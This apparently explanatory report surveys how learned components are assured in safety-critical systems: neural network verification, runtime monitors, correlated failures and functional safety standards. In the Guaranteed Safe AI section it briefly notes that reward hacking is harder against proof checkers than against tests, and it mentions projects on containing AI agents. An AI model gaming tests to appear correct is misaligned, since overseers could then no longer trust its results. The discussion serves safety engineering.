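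Suppose a picture has only two pixels, p and q, both with a brightness of 0.5, and ε is 0.1. The network has two neurons,

a = ReLU(p − q) and b = ReLU(q − p),

and calculates a score s = 0.3 − a − b. It answers "pedestrian" if s is positive. On the original picture, a and b are zero and s is 0.3.

The simplest method treats each neuron separately. Both pixels lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so p − q lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and a and b each lie between 0 and 0.2. The score is therefore at least 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.1. This bound is too low to prove anything, because it allows a and b to reach 0.2 together, which is impossible.

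Better tools keep track of how each neuron depends on the pixels. For any z between −0.2 and 0.2, ReLU(z) is never above the straight line 0.5z + 0.1. This gives

a ≤ 0.5(p − q) + 0.1 and b ≤ 0.5(q − p) + 0.1.

When the tool adds these, the pixels cancel out and a + b is at most 0.2. The score is at least 0.1, so the network is robust at this picture. With an ε of 0.2 it would not be robust, because the score is −0.1 when p is 0.7 and q is 0.3.

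In larger networks, even these straight-line bounds become loose after several layers. The tool then picks a neuron whose input could be positive or negative and examines the two cases separately. In the example, either p is at least as large as q, so b is zero, or q is larger and a is zero. The score is at least 0.1 in both cases. Each split can double the number of cases, so splitting on 300 neurons could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Good bounds let the tool dismiss most of these in large groups. Researchers call this combination of splitting and bounding "branch and bound".

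### From collision avoidance to the 2026 competition

The field's classic test is a set of 45 small networks for ACAS Xu, a system that gives unmanned aircraft turning instructions to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 neurons, five inputs (the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft) and five outputs, which are scores for the possible instructions. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues checked several properties of these networks, including whether a network could advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, which it must not do.

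This property covers a whole region of flight situations, and an engineer can connect it directly to a hazard. That makes it much more useful than robustness around a single example. Engineers can state such a property only because the inputs are physical quantities.

The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) gave the competing tools 116 seconds for each of the same 186 problems. Across the whole main track, the winning tool, alpha-beta-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

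A success rate of 94 percent is weak evidence about networks in use, because researchers propose problems that suit the current tools. The largest network has 138 million parameters and has been a competition problem since 2022. The two vision transformers, which belong to the same family of networks as modern language models, have two or three layers and are only about 60 percent accurate. For an object detection problem, the proposers replaced the main part of a well-known detector with a much smaller network. The pictures in that problem are 52 pixels high, while the pedestrian in Feifel and colleagues' braking calculation was about 190 pixels tall.

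In 2025 the National Academies judged that verification was orders of magnitude behind current perception models, and that existing methods could not feasibly be scaled to give meaningful guarantees for foundation models. Their evidence came from the 2023 competition, but the 2026 results give little reason to change either judgement.

Developers can make a network easier to verify by training it for that purpose, but this reduces its accuracy somewhat. Ladner and colleagues include results for networks that Konstantin Kaulen trained with recent methods of this kind. The networks classify small pictures from two standard collections, CIFAR-10 with ten classes and Tiny ImageNet with 200. The last column gives the share of test pictures that the network labels correctly and on which the winning tool proved it robust.

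| Pictures | Largest change to each pixel value | Labelled correctly | Labelled correctly and proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

Networks trained only for accuracy label more than 95 percent of CIFAR-10 correctly. The network in the second row offers protection from pixel changes of about 3 percent, but it mislabels 43 percent of ordinary pictures. Few safety cases could justify that tradeoff. Larger networks do not necessarily help. A wider version of the network in the first row labelled 85.4 percent correctly, but the share proved robust fell to 60.3 percent. Even with 1,000 seconds per picture, the tool ran out of time on 14.3 percent of them, about twice as many as for the narrower network.

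The tools also make mistakes. Eight of the thirteen entrants gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. One tool did so 955 times, partly because of a last-minute bug, and the winner did so once. These counts may miss some errors, because the organisers generally did not know the right answers in advance and marked a claimed proof as wrong only when another tool found a valid counterexample. Rounding also causes problems, because many tools assume exact arithmetic while a real network computes with rounded numbers. A certifier applying DO-333's soundness requirement would want separate evidence about the tool before accepting its result. The organisers hope eventually to require each tool to write out its proof so that another program can check it.

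### Why nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels

A proof that a detector finds every pedestrian would need a formula that identifies, by pixel values, every picture that contains a pedestrian. The National Academies give the similar example of a car in an image and find no clear way to specify it. Pictures of a man in a dark coat at night and a child in a yellow raincoat may have no pixel values in common. Anyone who had the formula could in principle use it as the detector instead of training one.

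Proofs of local robustness use a person's label in place of the formula. A person marks one picture as "pedestrian", and the tool proves that the network gives almost identical pictures the same label. The proof does not extend to what the car sees on the road, because its camera will practically never record a picture that close to one in the test set. Robustness does not imply accuracy either, since a network that answers "pedestrian" to every picture is perfectly robust.

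Small changes to pixel values also poorly represent what happens on a road. If a pedestrian takes one step to the left, many pixels change by far more than ε. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop Rajeev Alur organised for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, contrasts the artificial changes that researchers study with rain, fog and deliberate alterations to a scene. The participants found that formal verification often cannot handle properties that depend on what a picture means, because such properties typically have no mathematical form.

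Some researchers have tried more realistic changes. In one set of competition problems, the camera moves, but by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car travelling at 30 km/h covers in about a millionth of a second.

Other researchers attach a second network that generates pictures. In a problem from Stony Brook University, the generator receives a distance and four numbers that vary the scene, and produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance ahead. The first network estimates the distance from the picture, and the tool tries to prove that the estimate stays close to the distance the generator received. Engineers would care about this property, and the National Academies consider this kind of work promising. But the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce. If the generator's training pictures contained no fog, the proof probably will not apply to fog.

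Formal methods are much more useful for learned controllers than for learned perception. A controller's inputs are often a few speeds, angles and distances, and engineers already know how to write requirements for these. For a camera-based detector, a robustness proof can be one item of evidence in a safety case, for example that the detector tolerates sensor noise or slight tampering with the image. Engineers still have to rely on testing to support the main claim, that the detector finds the people in front of the car.

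### Guaranteed Safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a more ambitious use of proof in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They describe a family of approaches with three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

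For example, an AI system might design a controller for an electricity grid. The world model would describe power stations, cables, demand and weather, with probabilities where they are known. The specification might require the probability of a blackout to stay below a small limit, and operators would install the controller only with a proof that it meets this requirement. They would not need a proof about the large AI model that designed it, so this approach avoids the problem of scale if the controller is simple enough to verify. The specification would also be stated in terms of blackouts, the harm operators want to prevent, rather than pixels.

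Bloomfield and Rushby rate the proposal above the other frameworks they examined, but they object that it covers only three of the eight steps in the traditional process: the environment, the safety requirements and verification. They accept that the other five may be implicit. But those five include hazard analysis, requirements validation and the overall assurance case, which they regard as the most important, difficult and failure-prone steps.

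The Boeing 737 MAX shows why this objection matters. If the engineers' world model had assumed a working sensor, a verifier could have produced a valid proof that MCAS was safe. Including a faulty sensor in the model would have made the proof fail and exposed the danger, so the result depends on whether a hazard analysis had already found the fault. The proposal allows developers to do a hazard analysis before they write the world model, but it offers no particular method for that analysis, and the guarantee is no better than the analysis.

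Ammann, who also co-wrote the proposal, gives these steps more space in the 2026 programme plan. The plan includes work on tools to help people state their requirements and to expose edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions in a specification. This work resembles hazard analysis and requirements validation, though Ammann treats it mainly as a question of how people and AI systems work together. Bloomfield and Rushby would probably still find it incomplete. They accept that modern notations allow some automatic checks of requirements, but hold that the overall process needs human skill and experience.

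Andrew Dickson raised a different objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A proof applies to a mathematical model, and Dickson doubts that anyone can model the physical world, including human bodies and societies, precisely enough to get strong guarantees about it. One of the 2026 competition problems, which is to prove that a learned controller keeps a small drone stable, shows the difficulty on a small scale. To make the task manageable, the proposers replaced the equations for the drone's motion with another neural network trained to approximate them. A successful proof therefore applies to the approximation, and someone still has to show that it matches the drone's actual motion closely enough.

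To deal with imperfect knowledge, Ammann wants world models to include quantities to which nobody can assign a probability, as well as those with known odds. A proof then has to hold across the whole range of possibilities. Ammann also proposes checking during operation whether observations still agree with the model. These measures reduce the danger, but if the modellers allow for everything they are unsure about, they may find that no useful controller meets the specification. The method is therefore most plausible for systems that people already model well, such as electricity grids, and much less plausible for an AI system that talks to millions of people.

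### What AI-written proofs change

By 2026, AI models could write long formal proofs, which weakens one of the oldest arguments against formal methods, their cost. Nobody has to trust the AI, because a proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so an accepted proof is as good as one by a careful mathematician. The part of the checker that checks the steps, called the kernel, is small enough for experts to examine closely.

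Dalrymple points out another advantage in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published by the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Reward hacking is much harder against a proof checker than against a set of tests, because the code has to be correct in all cases, not just the tested ones.

AI can also write the verification tools. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. It came second in the 2026 competition, settling 3,108 problems with no recorded wrong answers. This record gives weaker assurance than a checked proof. Vibecheck does not have to write out its reasoning for a separate kernel to check, so anyone who relies on its verdict has to trust its code.

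For some systems, AI can search for a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but comparatively easy to check. A Lyapunov function is the standard example. It works like a measure of energy that is lowest in the desired state and keeps falling whenever the system is in any other state. If engineers can find such a function for a drone's controller, they know the drone will settle. Nobody can write one by hand for complicated systems, but a neural network can learn a candidate, and a verifier can then check it.

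None of this shows that the specification is right. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it, and an AI could prove this in seconds. The author forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. A similar gap would be hard to spot in a thousand pages of requirements for a car. An AI can help look for gaps. It can also write the specification, but then somebody has to judge whether it describes what people need. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will come to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them.

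A proof about a car's brakes would have the same limits. Engineers might prove that the car always stops before reaching any pedestrian the detector reports at 22 metres or more. The proof would assume that the road gives enough grip and that the detector reports the pedestrian at all. Ammann also mentions that a regulator who receives a proof needs good reason to believe that it concerns the system actually in use.

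In aviation, cheaper proofs would mostly strengthen verification, the step that already works best. They could save a great deal of money on testing and review but would do little about mistakes in the requirements. In computer security, by contrast, attackers regularly exploit plain programming errors, and a proof can rule out whole classes of them.

### The Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

Britain's main attempt to put these ideas into practice, ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, has moved in that direction. It began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple, with a budget of £59 million. The programme originally planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Its leaders hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be used only behind a "gatekeeper" that requires such guarantees.

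In November 2025 ARIA stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities. ARIA moved the £18 million for this work into tools for writing and checking proofs. According to Ammann, who has since succeeded Dalrymple as director, timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has also become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient instead.

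ARIA also cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems, though existing projects could finish. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware that people use. Their targets range from containing AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Until the projects report results, there is good reason to expect that proofs for such systems will take much less effort, but no measurement of how much less.

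The programme is due to end in late 2027. Ammann still hopes to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. For now, most of the new money is going to conventional software and hardware, where engineers can write down what correct behaviour means, unlike in learned perception.

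## Can conventional safeguards make up for a model that cannot be verified?

Engineers who cannot verify a pedestrian detector may still be able to verify a separate component that monitors it. Bloomfield and Rushby want to surround a large network with simpler components, including a guard, or runtime monitor, that checks the system while it runs and is simple enough for strong assurance. The safety claim then depends on the guard. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI, also describes supervision by conventional components. How well this works depends mostly on how difficult the monitor's task is.

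### Where checking is easier than deciding

The standard design is the simplex architecture, which has a primary controller, a monitor and a backup controller. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) explain that the primary controller can be a neural network, another complex program or a person. The monitor watches the system's state and hands control to the backup when the primary controller is about to cause danger. Engineers verify the monitor, the backup and the switch between the two controllers.

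In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Calculating whether an aircraft will hit the ground unless it pulls up now is much easier than flying a fighter well.

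The monitor has to act before the harm becomes unavoidable. A car half a metre from a wall at 160 km/h has not hit the wall yet, but no controller can save it. If the brakes can slow the car by *a* metres per second every second, a car at speed *v* needs v²/2a metres to stop. At a distance *d* from the wall, it is therefore safe only if

v² ≤ 2ad.

With *a* = 8 and the wall 50 metres away, the highest safe speed is about 102 km/h. The monitor does not override the primary controller below that speed, and it brakes just before the car reaches it. An engineer can check this rule by hand, and it stays the same if a new network replaces the old one. Hobbs and colleagues consider this a major advantage because engineers do not have to repeat the verification after every change to the primary controller.

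The rule works only if it describes the car accurately. On ice, *a* might be 2, and the safe speed would fall to about 51 km/h. For more complicated systems, engineers often cannot calculate all the safe states, so they settle for a smaller set that they can prove safe, and the monitor intervenes earlier than necessary. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem on a mobile robot. The system has several backup controllers and works out during operation which states they can recover from. The robot stayed safe when the researchers injected faults and when its primary controller was a network trained to imitate examples.

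Nuclear reactors suit this approach particularly well because instruments can measure the dangerous quantities directly and shutting down is a well-understood response. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a few measurements of flow, temperature, pressure and nuclear activity are enough to judge the state of the core, without detailed sensing inside it. An AI system might work on the hard problem of maximizing the power from the fuel, while a protection system compares those measurements with fixed limits and shuts the reactor down if they exceed them. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, but it can often circle at a safe height.

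Hobbs and colleagues warn that engineers still need some confidence in the primary controller even when it has a monitor. Suppose the monitor fails to stop one in every 10,000 dangerous commands. If the primary controller gives ten dangerous commands an hour, one will get through about every 1,000 hours. If it gives one dangerous command every 1,000 hours, one will get through about every 10 million hours.

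### A monitor that has to see

The rule for the wall depends on the car locating the wall correctly. To catch a detector's mistakes about pedestrians, a monitor has to determine whether somebody is in the road, which is the detector's own task. A camera-based monitor that could do this reliably could replace the detector, and engineers would have just as much trouble verifying it.

A monitor that uses LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses, has an easier task because it can report that something is in the way without recognising what it is. But it still has to detect the object. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, tested a self-driving golf cart whose safety monitor used LiDAR to cover the camera's blind spot. In the laboratory, the LiDAR failed to detect an obstacle in the blind spot or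 misjudged its distance. After the testers moved the obstacle to where the LiDAR could detect it, the cart still braked much later than it should have, given the LiDAR data.

This was an early prototype in a cramped room, so the result does not establish a general failure rate for LiDAR monitors. But it shows that a perception monitor needs its own evidence that it works. The blind-spot problem had not appeared in a fully virtual simulation.

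False alarms make the design harder. One mistaken brake signal brought the golf cart to a complete stop, and the team proposed reacting only after several signals in a row. Waiting also delays necessary stops, and there may be little time to spare. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a scenario in which the software loses track of a stopped car after the detector misses it nine times in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. A monitor would have to recognise the run of misses before the fourteenth, though it would not have to catch every one.

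### Detecting the edge of the operational domain

A monitor can also check whether the system is inside its operational domain. The National Academies give the example of a driver assistance system designed only for freeways in daylight and good weather. Satellite positioning can show whether the car is on a freeway, but checking for fog may require computer vision, and a learned fog detector will make errors too. Its developers have to collect examples of all the ways conditions can fall outside the domain, then choose a threshold that catches nearly every departure without too many false alarms.

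In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022), Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues calculate how much such checks help. In their invented example, a network must recognise stop signs on German roads and may miss at most 2 in 1,000 without a warning. They assume that 0.5 in 1,000 uses fall outside the domain and that the network always fails there. The table shows how many misses per 1,000 signs they can then allow the network itself, with each row adding a consideration to those above it.

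| Consideration | Misses allowed per 1,000 signs |
|---|---|
| The network is never used outside its domain | 2.0 |
| 0.5 in 1,000 uses are outside the domain | 1.5 |
| A runtime check catches some of the network's misses | 2.1 |
| A positioning check detects when the car is abroad | 2.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 test pictures has the wrong label | 1.5 |

The runtime check catches 85 of about 200 misses in testing, or 42.5 percent. Because the sample is small and Kläs and colleagues want 99.99 percent confidence, they count on it to catch only 30 percent. Both checks together raise the allowance from 1.5 to 2.5, and a small share of wrong labels cancels the whole gain. Safeguards of this quality are useful, but they do not make the requirement on the network a hundred or a thousand times less strict.

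A model can fail even inside its operational domain. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) varied the conditions for a standard pedestrian detector and found that its misses clustered among children, people who stood out poorly from the background, and people in moderate fog. A child crossing the road on a clear day is within almost any car's operational domain, so even a monitor that perfectly detected when the car left its domain would raise no alarm.

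### The arithmetic of two channels

Engineers call two components that can each prevent an accident two channels. Both have to fail for the accident to happen:

P(both fail) = P(model fails) × P(monitor fails, given that the model fails).

A model and a monitor that each fail once in 1,000 demands fail together once in a million only if their failures are independent. If the monitor misses a tenth of the cases the model gets wrong, they fail together once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often.

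The monitor's own failure rate can be 1 in 1,000 in both cases. Suppose 1 percent of demands occur in thick fog, where each channel fails one time in ten, and neither channel ever fails in clear air. Each channel then fails once in 1,000 demands overall. Even if their failures within the fog are independent, both fail in 1 percent of 1 percent of demands, or once in 10,000. Separate tests of the two channels would give excellent results without revealing that the channels tend to fail together.

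Testing the channels together can reveal dependence between their failures, but it takes much longer than testing them separately. By the 3/p rule, showing that the monitor misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the model's errors requires 3,000 such errors, with the monitor catching every one. The model errs once in 1,000 demands, so the test needs about 3 million demands. Showing directly that the pair fails less than once in a million demands takes just as many. Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments cannot justify an assumption of independence for the most demanding targets. Testers could collect the model's errors faster by driving only in fog, but they would then have to show that those errors are representative of errors in normal use.

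### Programs that fail together

Software engineers once hoped that separate teams would produce programs that fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each version had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment.

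Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. Six never failed, and 23 were correct more than 99.9 percent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, at least two would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

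Some of the shared mistakes came from the difficulty of the problem. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact mathematics but can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds numbers. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. Knight and Leveson found no fault in the specification that would explain these errors.

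The experiment used one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that multiple versions may be less reliable than a calculation based on independence predicts, not that they are useless. They advised against relying on the method where lives are at stake until more evidence was available.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 AI-written programs. The programs came from different AI models and were in three programming languages, yet at least two failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many made the same mistake of calculating the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

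Ron and colleagues also formed every group of three programs and let the majority decide. The average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million. Of the 17,296 groups, 11,844 never failed, but the rest failed about 416 times each on average, because a vote cannot correct a mistake that two of the three programs share. They consider this strong evidence for the method. It is strong evidence that voting can cheaply improve an ordinary program, but it gives little help to an engineer who needs to claim one failure in a million from three mediocre programs.

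Bloomfield and colleagues estimate from experiments with conventional software that adding a second, diverse program reduces the failure rate by a factor of ten to a hundred on average. Two programs that each fail once in 1,000 demands would then fail together between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 demands. However, an assessor cannot assume that a particular pair will achieve the average.

### Shared errors in perception

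Engineers have even more reason to expect shared errors from learned models, since developers often train them on the same or similar data. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared the mistakes of image classifiers and people picture by picture. Networks with different designs made very similar mistakes, but their mistakes overlapped with people's little more than chance would predict. No general rule predicts how much the errors of a new pair of models will overlap. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) measures error correlations but limits its conclusions to the datasets and models it studied.

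Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, propose a way to measure the overlap for object detectors. In one of their examples, two detectors look at a picture of a person, a bike and a dog. Both find the person, only one finds the bike, and neither finds the dog. Accepting every detection gives two correct objects out of three, and accepting only those on which both agree gives one. No voting rule can recover the dog. In general,

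share that all detectors get right ≤ reliability of the combination ≤ share that at least one gets right.

The upper limit tells engineers whether a second detector is worth adding before they choose how to combine the outputs.

Adding a different kind of sensor helps more than adding a second network that uses the same camera. Low sun, for example, can blind a camera without affecting radar. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) accepts that it is reasonable to assume sensors fail independently in isolated conditions like this, but finds that the assumption can be wrong in other cases. For example, software may freeze or delay the data before the car combines it, or bad weather may coincide with a worn or misaligned sensor.

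A car can treat disagreement between its sensors as a warning, but it gets no such warning when they all miss the same pedestrian. The car also needs a safe way to respond when the sensors disagree. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red when its two programs gave different results. A car on a motorway has no equally safe default, because braking hard is itself dangerous.

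### Calibrated uncertainty

As another safeguard, machine learning researchers propose that the model report how uncertain it is. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. For instance, 90 percent of the objects it labels "pedestrian" with a probability of 0.9 should be pedestrians. The National Academies recommend that cars act more cautiously when the model is uncertain. If the vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, the car can slow down and the system can try again at closer range.

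Calibrated probabilities give a model an advantage over a conventional program that gives only an answer. Calibration also needs comparatively little extra data, but the data must closely resemble what the model will process in use. Suppose a detector makes 1,000 detections with a stated probability of 0.9, 800 by day and 200 by night. If 784 of the daytime detections and 116 of the night ones are right, the total is 900 and the detector is perfectly calibrated overall. But it is right only 58 percent of the time at night, so its stated probability would be far too high for a car that drives mostly at night.

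Developers can calibrate the detector separately for day and night if they know in advance which conditions matter. Missed pedestrians are a more basic problem. If the detector draws no rectangle around a person, it has nothing to attach a low confidence to, and the planning software may treat the road as clear.

### Novelty detection

A novelty detector looks for inputs unlike anything in the training data. It raises an alarm if the network's internal representation of an object is far from its representations of familiar ones. The National Academies explain that this sometimes fails because a network learns only the features it needs for its training task. A network that learned to tell lorries from cars by their size, for example, might represent a large horse-drawn wagon almost exactly as it represents a lorry, so the detector would raise no alarm.

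Developers can test a novelty detector by keeping some kinds of object out of the training data and checking whether it flags them. The result predicts its performance on the road only if those objects are representative of future surprises, and the Academies conclude that nobody can check this before deployment. Kläs and colleagues similarly conclude that developers can measure how often a learned detector of out-of-domain inputs raises false alarms, but have no representative sample from which to measure how often it misses such an input. They recommend using these detectors as a last line of defence without counting them towards a numerical safety target.

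Retraining the network on the novelties that cars encounter, as the Academies advise, can create new errors as well as remove old ones. Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a network that detects attacks on computer systems, and its accuracy rose from 97.7 to 99 percent, but it misclassified 784 of the 170,603 test cases that it had previously got right. In a car, a retrained network might miss objects that the old one detected and that the LiDAR also misses. Bloomfield and colleagues did not test for this, but found no reason to rule it out. Engineers who rely on a network and a LiDAR monitor to detect what the other misses would therefore have to measure again, after each retraining, how often both fail together.

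## What have the functional safety committees argued about?

An engineer who wants to put a learned component into a factory robot or a train has to satisfy an assessor, who usually works from a standard. For industrial equipment, this is IEC 61508 or one derived from it. Committees of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) write these standards, and national standards bodies vote on the drafts. The committees have argued about whether the existing rules allow machine learning at all, what should replace them, and who knows enough to write the replacement.

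### One row in the 2010 edition

The second edition of IEC 61508, published in 2010, rates software techniques at each safety integrity level (SIL). Its table on software architecture includes a technique called "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) gives its rating as "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4. At SIL 1, according to *AI at work* (2021), the standard makes no recommendation for or against it. Developers may still use a technique rated "not recommended" if they justify it and the assessor agrees.

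*Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) reads the row as covering AI in general. It explains the rating by saying that AI may make some properties harder to achieve, such as correctness, simplicity, predictable behaviour and a testable design. It adds that the standards derived from IEC 61508 are just as strict.

Braband, of the railway manufacturer Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the testing company TÜV Rheinland, read the row more narrowly. The standard's explanation of the row concerns AI that forecasts and corrects faults. The next row, which has the same rating, covers dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system rearranges itself. Braband and Schäbe conclude that both rows are about how a control system reacts to its own faults, where an improvised reaction would make the system unpredictable. On this reading, the row does not apply to a network that detects obstacles on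 a railway line, because the network is not correcting faults.

The narrow reading fits the text better. The explanation mentions rules that engineers can derive from the specification and check against it, which describes the rule-based AI of earlier decades, not a trained network. But even if the narrow reading prevailed, a network would still have to meet the standard's other software requirements, and Ladkin's colleagues on the revision see no way for a deep network to do that.

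Braband and Schäbe therefore propose counting a neural network's errors toward the limit on random hardware failures. Functional safety engineers normally try to prevent software faults through a rigorous process and do not assign them a failure rate. Hardware failures are random, and each integrity level sets a maximum rate for them.

A continuously running SIL 2 function must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Suppose engineers allow a neural network half of that rate, and the network makes ten decisions a second. If every wrong decision were dangerous, it could make only one in about 72 billion decisions. The real requirement would be looser, because most systems can tolerate an isolated error.

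Braband and Schäbe also want the assessor to examine the learned model itself, because good summary statistics can hide a bad fit. They cite the statistician Francis Anscombe, who constructed four small data sets for which the usual statistics agree to two decimal places. A straight line describes one set well, but in the others the points follow a curve or a single point distorts the result. Engineers can see this at once on a graph, but they cannot draw a comparable graph for a network with millions of weights. In their own worked assessment, which they call academic, Braband and Schäbe examine a program that sorts objects into "left" and "right" using one number.

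*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that railways use neural networks to predict when track circuits and points will need maintenance, but not to detect obstacles on the track, because that function needs a high integrity level.

### Technology classes and usage levels

SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, published a more detailed treatment in January 2024 as ISO/IEC TR 5469. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report is a technical report, so it provides information but sets no requirements. Ladkin points out that courts may still treat such a document as a guide to how the profession thinks things should be done.

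The committee divided AI technology into three classes:

- **Class I.** Engineers can develop and review it using existing functional safety standards.
- **Class II.** Existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk sufficiently.
- **Class III.** Existing standards are not enough, and nobody knows of additional methods that would be.

One product may contain components of different classes. The software library that does a network's arithmetic can be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

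The committee also defined usage levels, which depend on what the AI does. The examples in this table are for a factory robot that must stop when a person comes too close.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and able to make its decisions automatically | A network detects people and stops the robot |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but unable to make its decisions | A network checks the safety sensors for signs of wear |
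| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make decisions automatically | An AI tool writes the program that stops the robot |
| B2 | Used only in development, where no automatic decision is possible | An AI tool helps to write a program that only displays sensor readings |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A network plans the robot's movements, which changes how often it has to stop for people |
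| D | Kept separate, so that it cannot affect the safety function | A network on another computer counts finished parts |

Engineers apply the existing standards to Class I technology at every level. They can also apply them to any class at level D, because the separation is what matters there. At levels A1 to C, Class II technology needs an "appropriate set of requirements", which the developers have to work out for themselves, and the committee knew of no adequate methods for Class III technology.

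To do this, they consider three stages: collecting data, deriving knowledge from it, and using that knowledge to process new inputs. At each stage they choose the properties they want, the methods for achieving them, and the criteria for accepting the result. Egawa and Mariani (2022) use performance as an example in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, a presentation of the draft. The developers have to define what counts as a correct output, and may then set criteria for single pixels, whole images, sequences or the entire data set.

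TR 5469 does not contain numerical thresholds for these criteria, so the line between Class II and Class III is hard to draw. A pedestrian detector belongs in Class II if additional methods can reduce its risk enough, but assessors disagree about whether they can. The classes give assessors a common vocabulary for this disagreement, but one assessor might still put the detector in Class II and approve it while another puts it in Class III and rejects it.

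The committee also identified a problem with fixing a network's weaknesses one at a time. In conventional software, engineers try to keep the safeguards against different hazards separate so they can test each one on its own. A network has no such separation, so training it on extra pictures of wheelchair users may make it worse at detecting children.

### Is the learned part an oracle or the controller?

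Ladkin, who worked on the revision of IEC 61508, objects to how TR 5469 describes an AI system. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (2024), Ladkin quotes a passage that divides AI into a model, which contains knowledge such as how to tell different inputs apart, and an algorithm, which uses the model to produce an output such as a prediction. Ladkin compares the model to an oracle that the algorithm consults. According to the passage, the algorithm contains little knowledge about the application, much like a software library, so engineers can often handle it under IEC 61508.

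This description suits some systems, such as certain theorem provers in which a general reasoning program passes questions about arithmetic to a specialised procedure. Ladkin argues that the description does not suit adaptive control, one of the first uses of neural networks in safety-critical systems.

In the early 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter, the NF-15B, with a neural network in its flight controls. The network was meant to let the pilot fly normally after losing some control surfaces, for instance through battle damage, and to improve certain manoeuvres. In this kind of system, the network receives the same sensor readings as a conventional controller, and its output modifies the commands to the aircraft's moving parts. The sensors then measure how the aircraft responds, and the cycle repeats.

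Ladkin compares the adaptive controller with the algorithm in the passage. The controller does not query a model of the aircraft and its surroundings, because its designers fixed in advance what information it would receive. It outputs a command that moves the aircraft. It also contains the neural network, so it cannot be treated as a conventional program with little knowledge of the application. An engineer who followed the passage would apply IEC 61508 to the component that the standard cannot handle.

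Ladkin calls the difference between a prediction and a command irreconcilable, but this part of the argument is weak because, as Ladkin acknowledges, the passage mentions predictions only as an example. The point about where the learning takes place is much stronger.

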